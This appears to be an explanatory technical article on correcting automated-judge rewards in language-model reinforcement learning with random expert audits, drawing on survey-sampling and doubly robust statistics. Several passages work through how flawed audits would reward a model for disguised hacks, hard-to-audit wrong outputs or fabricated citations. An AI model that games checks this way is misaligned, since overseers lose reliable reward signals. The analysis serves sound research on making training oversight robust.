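# Training Rewards from Automated Judges Corrected by Random Expert Audits

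## Cheap judges, scarce experts and how rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt and each answer gets a numerical score, called the reward. A small update to the model's parameters then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The procedure works the same way wherever the reward comes from. It could come from a doctor reading a proposed diagnosis, another language model grading an essay, or a program running the model's code against a few tests.

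The best available score usually costs too much to collect for every output, and the cheaper score is sometimes wrong. One remedy is to have an automated judge score every output and an expert check a small random sample. Those checks are used to correct the judge's scores so that, on average, the model gets the reward the expert would have given. Let J be the judge's score on an output and T (for "trusted") the expert's.

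### Why experts cannot score everything

Oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, and some tasks take them several hours, according to *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on testing the reliability of automated judges. Grading is also slow outside medicine. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to compare the finished pieces of work in each grading.

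A training run needs thousands of these grades. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a coding model in runs of 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task, for a total of 10,240 outputs per run. If each output took an hour to score, one expert working 2,000 hours a year would need about five years, and at the oncologist's rate the work would cost more than $5 million. The scoring also has to happen during training, because each step's outputs come from the model as updated by the previous step. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes this kind of live annotation as especially expensive.

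The older solution was to pay for human judgments once. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this method in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions then serve as rewards in training. Many developers now prompt a general-purpose language model to grade answers instead of training a custom reward model.

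The expert does not have to be a person. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding and arithmetic tasks in which the trusted score comes from a stronger automatic check, such as a full test suite, that in practice costs too much to run on every output. The expert can also be wrong. In GDPval, two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. T is simply the score that training is meant to maximize, so a perfect correction of the judge will reproduce any faults the expert has.

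### Two kinds of judge

In a typical use of a language model as judge, *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and the judge used it to rate the model's answer. That rating became the reward. The study compared five models as judges, keeping the rubrics the same. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst results was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge. Another language model graded HealthBench, so these scores also come from an automated judge. Some judges also pushed the model toward very long answers. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model on simulated patient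 consultations, uses a more elaborate method that splits the rubric into eight groups of criteria and sends each group to a separate call of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A weak test suite is also an error-prone judge. In SWE-Gym, the collection of programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model sees a bug report and a code repository, and its patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The builders of such collections check that the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, but this doesn't show whether other correct fixes would pass or wrong ones would fail. Zhang and colleagues had two language models look for errors and counted an error only when running the code reproduced it. Of the 2,001 tasks they assessed, 55% had a test that rejects some correct fix, for instance because the test calls a private function that the bug report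 never mentions. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, they found that 26.1% were wrong, though this figure is rough. It may be too low because the counting rule misses patches that are wrong only because the fix is incomplete. It may also be too high, because when two of the authors rechecked 15 of the patches counted as wrong by hand, one agreed with 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12.

During training, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalize correct behaviour (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). Test suites also repeat their errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, compared with about 105 in an extended version. A wrong program that passes the original tests will pass them every time the model writes it.

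### How a reward changes the model

Call the model π and its parameters θ, so that π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes output y in reply to prompt x. The simplest training rule, the policy gradient, changes the parameters after each output like this:

change in θ ∝ R × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The reward R scales the step in that direction. A reward of 2 doubles the step that a reward of 1 would give, a reward of 0 gives no step, and a negative reward reverses the step, which lowers the probability of y.

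The logarithm corrects for how often the model writes each output. The model writes likely outputs more often, so without this correction they would get more pushes than unlikely ones, even for the same reward. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, the rule divides each push by the output's probability, which cancels the effect. Averaged over everything the model might write, the change is the sum of R × ∇π over all outputs, which is the gradient of the expected reward.

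In practice this rule is noisy. Suppose every reward in a batch is either 10 or 11. Every output's probability then gets a strong push upward, with only a slightly stronger push for the better outputs, and it takes many samples for the difference to show. To reduce this noise, a reference level called the *baseline* is usually subtracted from each reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so an equal push on every output cancels on average, and the expected change in θ stays the same while its variance falls. The reward minus the baseline is the output's *advantage*.

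Where should the baseline come from? Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from the model's other attempts. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of four where only output a is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The differences from the mean are 0.75 for the correct output and −0.25 for each of the others. The standard deviation depends on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by 3, one less than the group size, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. Dividing by 4 gives a standard deviation of about 0.43 and advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. Li and colleagues use the first convention, as does the table below, which also shows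 the effect of a judge wrongly accepting output b.

| Output | Expert score | Advantage | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (correct) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| b (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| c (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.87 |
| d (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.87 |

One mistake by the judge changes all four advantages. Output b now has the same advantage as the correct answer, and the correct answer's advantage drops by almost half.

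If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. This happens a lot. In three of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, 2,365 of 3,840 groups had any spread in their rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the outputs succeed or nearly all fail, and Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for this reason. (A purist might object that the group mean includes the output's own reward, whereas a baseline should not depend on the output it applies to. With the mean alone this only changes the scale. Comparing each output with the mean of the other three would give 1 and −1/3, which is 4/3 times 0.75 and −0.25.)

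### Bias and variance

Any reward that stands in for the expert's score can be off in two ways. Fix one output, with expert score T, and let R be a reward that may depend on chance, for instance on whether an expert happened to check that output. The *bias* of R is its average over the random draws minus T. A reward with zero bias is *unbiased*. The *variance* of R is the average squared distance between R and its own average. Together they account for the whole error:

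average of (R − T)² = bias² + variance

Noise and bias in the reward affect training differently. In the policy gradient, the push is proportional to R, so a reward that is right on average gives a push that is right on average. The noise cancels over many outputs, though training needs more outputs or smaller steps. Bias stays in the push however many outputs the model writes. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its push is not strictly proportional to R, which complicates matters for a noisy reward.) Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which randomly flipping up to 15% of pass/fail verdicts did little harm to training, as long as the flips were drawn afresh each time. If a test suite always accepts the same wrong program, the error does not average out.

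### A running example

Suppose a model has written 1,000 outputs and half of them are correct. Scores are 0 or 1. The judge is right on 90% of the correct outputs and on 90% of the wrong ones. An expert can check only about 100 outputs, so the expert audits each output at random with probability p = 0.1. Let Z be 1 if the output is audited and 0 otherwise.

| Kind of output | Number | T | J | T − J | Expected audits |
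|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge accepts | 450 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Correct, judge rejects | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong, judge accepts | 50 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Wrong, judge rejects | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The 50 wrong outputs that the judge accepts are *hacks*, whether or not they look like cheating. They make up 10% of the outputs it accepts, so this judge is much more reliable than SWE-Gym's tests.

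The judge gives correct outputs an average score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, while the expert gives them 1 and 0. Training relies on the gap between these two averages, which is 0.8 under the judge instead of 1. This bias doesn't show up in the average over the whole batch, which is 0.5 for both the judge and the expert. On any single output, the judge's score is either exactly right or off by a full point.

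With these ingredients there are three simple ways to set the reward.

The first option is to use J alone, which saves the expert's time. But the rewards are then biased, because the 50 hacks get full reward every time they appear, and training can teach the model to produce more of them.

The second is to learn only from the audited outputs, giving each the reward T. These outputs are a fair sample because they are drawn at random, but this method discards about 900 of the 1,000 outputs. Even more is lost in GRPO, which needs to compare each output with others. In groups of four, only about 5% would contain two or more audited outputs, and fewer than 3% would contain two whose scores differ.

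The third keeps every output in the batch and gives it the reward ZT/p, the *weighted-audit reward*. An unaudited output gets 0. An audited one gets its expert score divided by the probability of the audit, so here a correct output gets 10 if the expert checks it and nothing if not. Averaged over the draw, that is

p × (T/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = T

so the reward is unbiased. Statisticians know the method as inverse probability weighting, and its classic form comes from a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. If a survey interviews one household in ten, each answer has to stand for ten households. The division matters most when the audit probability varies between outputs. Without it, an output with a 20% chance of an audit would earn twice the average reward of an equally good output with a 10% chance, and the model would learn to write whatever attracts audits.

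The weighted-audit reward is right on average but usually far off for an individual output. Nine in ten correct outputs get 0, the same as a wrong one, and the tenth gets ten times the reward it should. The weighted-audit reward also leaves out the judge's 1,000 scores, which are already available and mostly right, so the corrected reward, J + (Z/p)(T − J), includes them.

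## The corrected reward and the conditions that keep it unbiased

The corrected reward gives every output the judge's score. Where an expert audits the output, it also adds the residual T − J, divided by the audit probability:

R = J + (Z/p)(T − J)

An unaudited output has Z = 0 and keeps the judge's score. At p = 0.1, an audited output gets the judge's score plus ten times the residual. In the running example the four kinds of output fare as follows:

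| Kind of output | J | T | R if audited | R if not audited | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, judge rejects | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, judge accepts (hack) | 1 | 0 | −9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, judge rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hack gets a reward of −9 when it is audited, which happens a tenth of the time, and 1 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0. A correct output that the judge rejects gets 10 when audited and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. On the other 900 outputs the judge is right, so the residual is zero and the reward equals the expert's score with or without an audit.

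The reward of −9 for a hack that the expert scores 0 makes up for the hacks that nobody checked. For every hack the expert catches, about nine others receive a reward of 1, so the average is 0. If an audit only replaced the judge's score with the expert's, a hack would get 0 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.9. Li and colleagues use the same expression for the hacks in their coding tasks, a + (c − a)/p, where a is the reward for passing the weak check and c is the reward a hack should get on average. With a = 1, c = 0 and p = 0.1, it comes to −9.

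The proof that R is unbiased takes three lines. Fix one output, so that J and T are plain numbers and only Z is random. Z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p, and

average of R = J + (average of Z / p)(T − J)
= J + (p/p)(T − J)
= T

The quality of the judge appears nowhere in these lines. Regrouping the terms shows why:

R = (Z/p) T + (1 − Z/p) J

The judge's score is multiplied by 1 − Z/p, which is 1 without an audit and −9 with one, and averages zero. The score therefore cancels out of the average reward, whatever its value. If the judge were wrong about every output, correct outputs would receive 10 with an audit and 0 without one, wrong outputs would receive −9 and 1, and the averages would still be 1 and 0. The average also stays the same if the judge grades out of 100 by mistake. If it gives 70 to a correct output, the reward is 70 without an audit and 70 −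 690 = −620 with one, so the average is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 620 = 1. Such a reward is unbiased but far too noisy to train on.

### From one output to the policy gradient

In the policy gradient, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) traces to a 1992 paper by Williams, the reward only multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability. Write s for that gradient. For a batch of n outputs the estimated policy gradient is

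g = (1/n) × (R₁s₁ + R₂s₂ + … + Rₙsₙ)

The audit draw happens after the model has written the outputs, so every s is already a fixed vector. Averaging over the draw replaces each R with its T, which gives exactly the gradient that a full audit of the same batch would give. This holds for every batch the model might write, so the expected gradient over batches is that of the expert's score.

Subtracting the group mean doesn't disturb this, because a mean is also linear in the rewards. Take the group of four from the GRPO example, where output a is correct, b is a hack, and c and d are wrong outputs that the judge rejects. Only an audit of b changes any reward. Without one the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and with one they are 1, −9, 0, 0. The advantages, without the division by the standard deviation, are:

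| Output | b not audited | b audited | Average at p = 0.1 | Using the expert's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (correct) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| b (hack) | 0.5 | −7 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| c (wrong) | −0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| d (wrong) | −0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The averages match the expert's column, although neither draw comes close to it. When the expert catches b, the wrong outputs c and d get a strong push upward because their rewards are so much higher than −9. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a theoretical study of training on flawed automatic checks, similarly warns that its own audit-based correction points the right way on average, but that the correction from a single batch may fail to reduce hacks.

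Li and colleagues prove the general statement only for advantages that subtract the group mean. Their proof doesn't require audit decisions to be independent. The expected gradient is the same whether an expert checks whole groups or single outputs, as long as each output has the same chance of an audit. The result doesn't hold if the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, or if there is gradient clipping or another nonlinear step between the rewards and the parameters.

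The equality also applies only to a single update from a given set of parameters. After that update, the noise leaves the model with slightly different parameters than a full audit would have produced, and the next batch is sampled from this model. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a whole training run will end up where a fully audited run would.

### Every output needs a chance of an audit

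The proof relies on the average of Z being exactly p and on J and T being fixed before the draw. Most of the ways the corrected reward fails in practice violate one of these conditions.

If p is zero for some output, the correction never applies and its reward is always J. A designer may choose this for outputs the judge has already rejected, since having an expert check them seems wasteful. Neither Moya and colleagues nor Li and colleagues audit rejected outputs. Both set up their analysis so that the weak check never rejects a correct output, so a rejected output has a residual of zero and an audit would change nothing.

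The judge in the running example rejects 50 correct outputs. If the expert checks only what the judge accepts, hacks still average 0, but those 50 outputs get 0 every time, so correct outputs average 0.9 instead of 1. The average understates the harm, because the 50 outputs are the kinds of answer the judge misreads, and training never encourages the model to write them. This would matter a great deal in SWE-Gym, whose tests often reject correct fixes.

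Moya and colleagues show in an appendix that the probability of a correct output is the probability of acceptance, minus the probability of a hack, plus the probability of a correct output that the check rejects. A correction that uses only accepted outputs can reduce hacks and raise acceptance, but the model will give fewer correct answers overall if the last probability falls by more than the two gains combined.

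Any positive audit probability restores unbiasedness. The expert could check each accepted output with probability 19% and each rejected one with probability 1%, which comes to the same 100 audits because the judge accepts half of the 1,000 outputs. However, a correct output that the judge rejects would then get a reward of 100 if the expert audits it.

A practical rule can also create a gap in the audits by accident. If the experts refuse to audit anything over 20 pages, a short hack gets an average reward of 0 but a long one always gets 1, so training favours long hacks. The share of outputs the experts won't audit can start out tiny and grow, because training changes what the model writes.

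### The draw has to follow the recorded probability

Every output must have some chance of an audit, and p in the formula must be the true probability of one. If the plan sets p at 10% but the experts audit only half of the selected outputs, the true probability is 5%, and a hack's corrected reward averages 0.5 instead of 0.

The audit probability may differ between outputs and may depend on anything known before the draw, including the prompt, the output's text and the judge's score. The draws don't have to be independent. Picking exactly 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random also works, because the formula requires only each output's own audit probability, which is 0.1 in this case.

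What it can't accommodate is an expert who looks through the batch and picks out whatever seems suspicious. Experts are good at this, which is precisely the difficulty, because their choice then depends on the score they would give. Say that a crude hack has a 50% chance of catching the expert's eye and a well-disguised one 2%, while the formula still divides by 0.1. The averages are

crude hack: 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4
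disguised hack: 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8

The expert would score both 0. Training on these averages discourages crude hacks more strongly than intended, but it also rewards the model for disguising hacks.

Letting the expert choose which outputs to audit causes the same failure as a wrong p, because nobody knows each output's chance of being audited. The remedy is to use suspicion to set that chance. The expert, or a program, first marks the outputs that look odd. Marked outputs get p = 0.5, the rest get p = 0.05, and a random number generator decides which to audit. A marked hack then gets 1 − 1/0.5 = −1 if audited and 1 if not, which averages 0. An unmarked hack gets 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 if audited and 1 if not, which also averages 0.

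### The judge's score has to come before the audit

Audits are valuable training data for the judge. But retraining the judge on a batch's audits and then rescoring that whole batch before applying the correction breaks the proof, because J now depends on Z.

The problem is clearest with a judge that memorizes audited outputs. After an audit of a hack, the retrained judge gives that hack 0, so the residual is 0 − 0 = 0, the tenfold correction is also 0, and the reward is 0. Without the audit, the judge still gives the hack 1, and the reward is 1. The average reward is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as with the naive replacement of scores. The correction fails because the judge was retrained on the same outputs used to measure its errors.

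Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Model-assisted estimation in high-dimensional settings for survey data* (2020) notes that a predictor fitted on the sample biases the survey estimate, although for a wide class of predictors the bias vanishes as the population and the sample grow. This result helps with a simple regression, where one data point hardly moves the fit, but not with the memorizing judge, whose hacks average 0.9 however large the batch is. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) states the requirement for randomized experiments, where the predictions must be built without using the random assignment.

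Cross-fitting repairs the problem and still uses every audit. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Split the batch at random into two halves, A and B, and draw the audits separately in each half.
2. Train one copy of the judge on the audits from A, and another on the audits from B.
3. Score the outputs in B with the copy trained on A, and the outputs in A with the copy trained on B.
4. Compute the corrected reward for every output from that score and its own audit, if it had one.

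Once the audits in A are over, the score J of any output in B is a fixed number, and the draw that decides whether the expert checks that output hasn't influenced it. The three-line proof therefore applies, whatever happened in A. The draws need to be separate because, if someone picks exactly 100 outputs from the whole batch, 60 audits in A mean 40 in B, so the outputs in B no longer have a 10% chance each once the draw in A is known. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) describes the same method under the name Cross-PPI, which comes from work by Zrnic and Candès on combining predictions with a small set of human labels.

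Reinforcement learning allows an even simpler approach because new outputs arrive at every step. The judge can learn from the audits of step 1 and then score only the outputs of step 2 and later, so each score is fixed before the random draw that decides whether that output is audited. If the model writes the same wrong program again at step 2, that counts as a new output with a new draw, so the judge can use what it learned from the earlier audit. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a related gradient estimate, in which a weight sets how much the judge's labels count. The weight may change at every step, and in the standard, unbiased version of the method, the gradient stays correct on average as long as each weight depends only on earlier batches.

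A similar problem can occur without retraining. Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice, so one version may score the labelled data and a later version the rest. In the corrected reward, the J at the front of the formula and the J inside the residual would then come from different judges. If the old version rejected a hack and the new one accepts it, the residual is 0 − 0 while the base score is 1, and the hack keeps its full reward even when the expert catches it. Storing the score once and using it in both places avoids this problem, and also the same mismatch from judges that give different answers when asked twice.

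### Unfinished audits

Experts don't complete every audit. They run out of time or can't make sense of an output, and the software then has to handle an audit that was drawn but never finished. The easiest option is to treat the output as if it had never been selected.

Suppose experts give up on 40% of their audits of hacks, because hacks tend to be tangled, and finish all other audits. A hack now has a 10% chance of selection but only a 6% chance of a completed audit. Its average reward is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × (−9) = 0.4. Deleting the unfinished outputs from the batch barely helps. They then contribute nothing, and the average contribution of a hack is 0.9 × 1 + 0.06 × (−9) = 0.36. Either way, the model gets a positive average reward for wrong outputs that are hard to audit. This reward rises with the rate at which experts give up, so training will push that rate up.

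The safest policy is to follow up on every selected audit until someone completes it. If that costs too much, a more senior expert could take a random half of the unfinished audits, and the software could double the correction for each. The earlier hack would then get a correction of −20 with probability 0.02 and −10 with probability 0.06, which sums to −1 on average and cancels the judge's score of 1. This works only if the senior expert finishes every audit in that half.

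### When the expert is wrong

None of the conditions so far concerns whether T deserves the trust that training places in it. Suppose the expert reports T + e, where e is an error. Averaging over the draw and over the error gives

average of R = T + average of e

If the error e averages zero for each output, the reward stays unbiased but gets noisier, because the factor 1/p multiplies e along with the rest of the residual.

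Disagreement between experts, which was common in GDPval, can be of this kind. Suppose 70% of qualified experts would accept a certain output, and define its T as 0.7. An expert drawn at random from the pool reports 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). If the judge accepts the output and p = 0.1, the reward is 1 with no audit, 1 if the expert agrees, and −9 if the expert disagrees. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × (−9) = 0.7, which equals T. One opinion per audit is therefore enough, as long as the expert is chosen at random.

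If every output is either right or wrong and experts carelessly misreport 10% of each kind, their reports average 0.9 for correct outputs and 0.1 for wrong ones. Each output's score is therefore biased, because an error can only lower a score of 1 or raise a score of 0. But the average report is 0.1 + 0.8T for every output, where T is the true score. The constant 0.1 cancels like a baseline, and the factor 0.8 shrinks all the training updates by the same proportion, which slows training without changing its direction.

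The experts' errors must average zero for each output separately, or at least amount to the same simple rescaling for every output. If experts overrate long answers by 0.2 and underrate short ones by 0.2, their average error over the batch may be zero, but their ratings still train the model to write long answers.

Errors that all the experts share are the worst case. If they all accept fabricated citations that look professional, and the judge does too, every audit matches the judge's verdict. The residual is then always zero, and a fabricated citation of this kind gets a reward of 1 each time, however many audits are run. The record of rewards and audits is the same as for an honest citation that everyone rightly accepts. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for their strong automatic check, since training would push the model toward any blind spots it had. Moya and colleagues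 exclude systematic labelling errors from their guarantee.

More audits reduce noise in the corrected reward, but only better audits or a different kind of expert can change its target.

### Origins in survey sampling and missing data

The corrected reward is older than language models by decades. Horvitz and Thompson's method, the source of the weighted-audit reward, makes no use of predictions. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman studied one that does, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator. It starts from a prediction m for every member of the population, based on information such as a census, and adds the weighted errors of those predictions in the sample:

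estimated total = sum of m over everyone + sum of (y − m)/p over the sample

Here y is the true value, known only for the people interviewed in the survey. If we replace m with J and y with T, and treat the batch of outputs as the population, the formula becomes the sum of the corrected rewards. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states the familiar guarantee that the estimate is unbiased regardless of how good the predictions are, as long as they don't depend on the sample.

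Machine learning researchers arrived at the same formula under the name prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It averages a model's predictions over a large dataset and corrects the average with the mean error on a small labelled part. Mozer shows that for a population mean this is algebraically identical to the difference estimator. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) makes the same connection for a version by Zrnic and Candès in which some data points are more likely to be labelled than others, just as some outputs can be more likely to be audited under the corrected reward. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the idea to training by predicting gradients instead of survey answers.

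A survey usually estimates a single number, such as an average income, so it can apply one correction to the whole. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does this with predicted questionnaire answers, lowering the estimate if the predictions are too high and raising it if they are too low. A single correction is useless for training, because adding the same amount to every reward works like a change of baseline, which cancels from the expected gradient.

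Mozer's analysis of experiments with machine-scored essays shows that if the scoring errors differ between the treated and control groups, using one correction for both leaves the estimated effect biased by the difference between the two average errors. Extra labelling does not reduce that bias. The same problem arises in the running example with correct and wrong outputs. The average residual is +0.1 for correct outputs and −0.1 for wrong ones, so a shared correction averages zero and the gap between their rewards stays at 0.8. Mozer's solution is to correct each group separately. The corrected reward does this without anyone having to sort the outputs into correct and wrong beforehand, which would be impossible in training, because each residual is applied to the output it came from.

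A second line of descent runs through medical statistics. In 1994 Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao studied regressions in which some of the explanatory variables are missing for some subjects. Their work is the classic source for augmented inverse probability weighting, which weights the complete records by the inverse of their chance of being complete and then adds a term that uses predictions for everyone. In the notation of audits it reads

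R = ZT/p − ((Z − p)/p) J

The first part is the weighted-audit reward, and the second is the augmentation, which averages zero because Z averages p. Multiplying out gives J + (Z/p)(T − J) again. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency brought this form to language models in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024). They trained on texts with numerical reader responses. Their method combined weights from the known random assignment of texts to readers with a separate model that predicts the response.

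In a medical study, though, patients miss appointments for their own reasons, so the statistician has to estimate the probability that each record would be complete. With random audits, whoever runs the training chooses that probability.

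## What double robustness means when audits are random by design

A *doubly robust* estimate uses predictions of the unobserved values and the probability that each value is observed, and only one of these has to be right. The corrected reward has this form, with the judge supplying the predictions. This suggests that a good judge can make up for wrong audit probabilities, but how useful that is depends on where the probabilities come from.

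### Evaluating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under an old decision rule, or policy, to estimate how well a new one would do. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the example of a website that shows ads. For each visitor, the log contains the ad the old policy chose and whether the visitor clicked. The new policy would often have chosen a different ad, and nobody knows whether the visitor would have clicked it.

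The direct method fits a reward model to the log and averages its predictions for the ads the new policy would choose, so any error in the model carries over to the answer. Inverse probability weighting uses only the visitors for whom both policies chose the same ad, and divides each click by the probability of that choice. This is right on average if the probabilities are right, but noisy. The doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and adds the weighted error wherever the two policies agree:

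estimate for one visitor = m + (I/q)(r − m)

Here m is the predicted reward for the ad the new policy chooses, r is the logged reward, I is 1 if the old policy chose that ad and 0 otherwise, and q is the recorded probability that the old policy would choose it.

This becomes the corrected reward when we replace the choice of ad with the choice of whether to audit. The log contains an expert score only for audited outputs, and the "new policy" is to audit everything. Then m corresponds to J, r to T and I to Z.

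Dudík and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They knew how many times each of about 3.9 million users had visited a web portal, and the average was 23.8 visits. They hid most of these counts, revealing each with a probability that depended on the user's features, and then tried to estimate the average. Adding a linear prediction of the visits to the weighted estimate reduced its typical error by 13.6% on average.

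They also used nine classification datasets and revealed, for each example, only whether one randomly picked label was right. The direct method misjudged a classifier's error rate by 0.06 to 0.28, while the bias of the other two methods never exceeded 0.007. The prediction helped even more when they trained classifiers on the estimated losses. On a set of handwritten digits, one learning algorithm had an error rate of 64% with weighting alone and 9% with the doubly robust estimate. Because the researchers set the probabilities themselves in all these tests, the gains over weighting alone came from lower noise, and the tests don't show whether a good prediction can make up for wrong probabilities.

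### The product of two errors

Suppose the true audit probability is p, but the software divides by a recorded probability q. For a fixed output, Z still averages p, so

average of R = J + (p/q)(T − J)

Subtracting T gives the bias:

bias = (J − T) − (p/q)(J − T) = (1 − p/q)(J − T)

The first factor is the error in the probability and the second is the judge's error. If either is zero, the bias is zero, which is what double robustness means. If both are small, the bias is even smaller. For example, if the first factor is 0.1 and the judge is off by 0.1, the bias is only 0.01. Dudík and colleagues prove the same formula for off-policy evaluation.

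In the earlier case of experts who skip half of their audits, the first factor is 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so half of the judge's error survives. In the running example, with q fixed at 0.1, the average rewards are:

| True p | 1 − p/q | Hack | Correct, judge rejects | Gap between all correct and all wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
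| 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1.2 |

At p = 0.05, a hack receives the same average reward as a correct output that the judge rejects. If the experts audit more than planned, the correction is too large. The last column also includes the 900 outputs that the judge scores correctly.

The formula applies to each output separately. A judge with 90% accuracy is entirely wrong about one output in ten, and on those outputs the second factor is a full point, so 90% accuracy doesn't reduce every bias to a tenth.

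A wrong probability also affects the weighted-audit reward, ZT/q, which then averages (p/q)T. If the experts skip half the audits of every kind, this reward halves on average for every output, so training slows down but keeps the same direction. The corrected reward averages (p/q)T + (1 − p/q)J, a blend of the expert's and the judge's scores, which changes the direction of training. The weighted-audit reward is therefore safer when the error in p is the same for every output. If the error varies between outputs, the weighted-audit reward is wrong for every correct output whose p differs from q, while the corrected reward is wrong only where the judge is also wrong.

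### Why a designed draw makes the judge's accuracy irrelevant to bias

In a designed audit, a random number generator selects the outputs the expert checks, using probabilities that the software logs before the draw. Moya and colleagues audit each accepted output independently with a probability of 1, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the experiment. Li and colleagues also draw independently in one of their designs. If the experts complete every audit, q equals p and the first factor in the bias is zero. The randomization alone then keeps the reward unbiased, and the judge affects only the noise.

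In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) take the same view of their doubly robust (DR) method, which extends the ad example to sequences of decisions. When the action probabilities are known, they write, "we are only interested in DR's variance-reduction benefit."

The judge could serve as a backup for faulty audits only if it were right about every output for which p and q differ, and there would be little need to audit a judge that reliable. Nobody could confirm that it was right either, because the evidence about the judge comes from the same faulty audits.

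Checking the audits is more useful, though a simple count won't find every fault. With 1,000 outputs and p = 0.1, there should be about 100 audits, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If the experts skip half of them, the count drops to around 50 and the fault is obvious. But if 50 of the outputs are hacks and the experts skip only those, the expected count drops from 100 to 95, which could easily be chance. The audit probability is then zero for every hack, and all 50 keep their full reward. This is one more reason to follow up on every selected audit.

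### When nobody chose the probabilities

The second protection is valuable when someone has to estimate the probabilities. Dudík and colleagues give the example of a survey that some people don't answer. A statistician can use age, sex and income to estimate each person's chance of responding, or to predict the missing answers. The doubly robust estimate is right if either the model of who responds or the model of the answers is right.

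Unfinished audits create the same situation. In the earlier example, where experts finish only 60% of the audits of hacks, p is 0.06 and 40% of the judge's error remains. If the developers estimate the completion rate at 70%, they divide by 0.07 instead of 0.1, and the remaining error falls to 1 − 0.06/0.07, or about 14%. A better judge now reduces the bias further. If it gives the hack 0.3 instead of 1, the bias falls from 0.14 to about 0.04.

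Convenience samples are harder to handle because they involve no random draw. The expert scores might come from outputs that customers complained about, or from raters who were easy to recruit. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) studies this problem for evaluations that estimate an average human rating. In its setting, the raters and conversations differ from the population of interest, and some raters drop out. In two real datasets it cites, 15.4% of raters failed attention checks and 6.9% never gave a rating after the opening survey.

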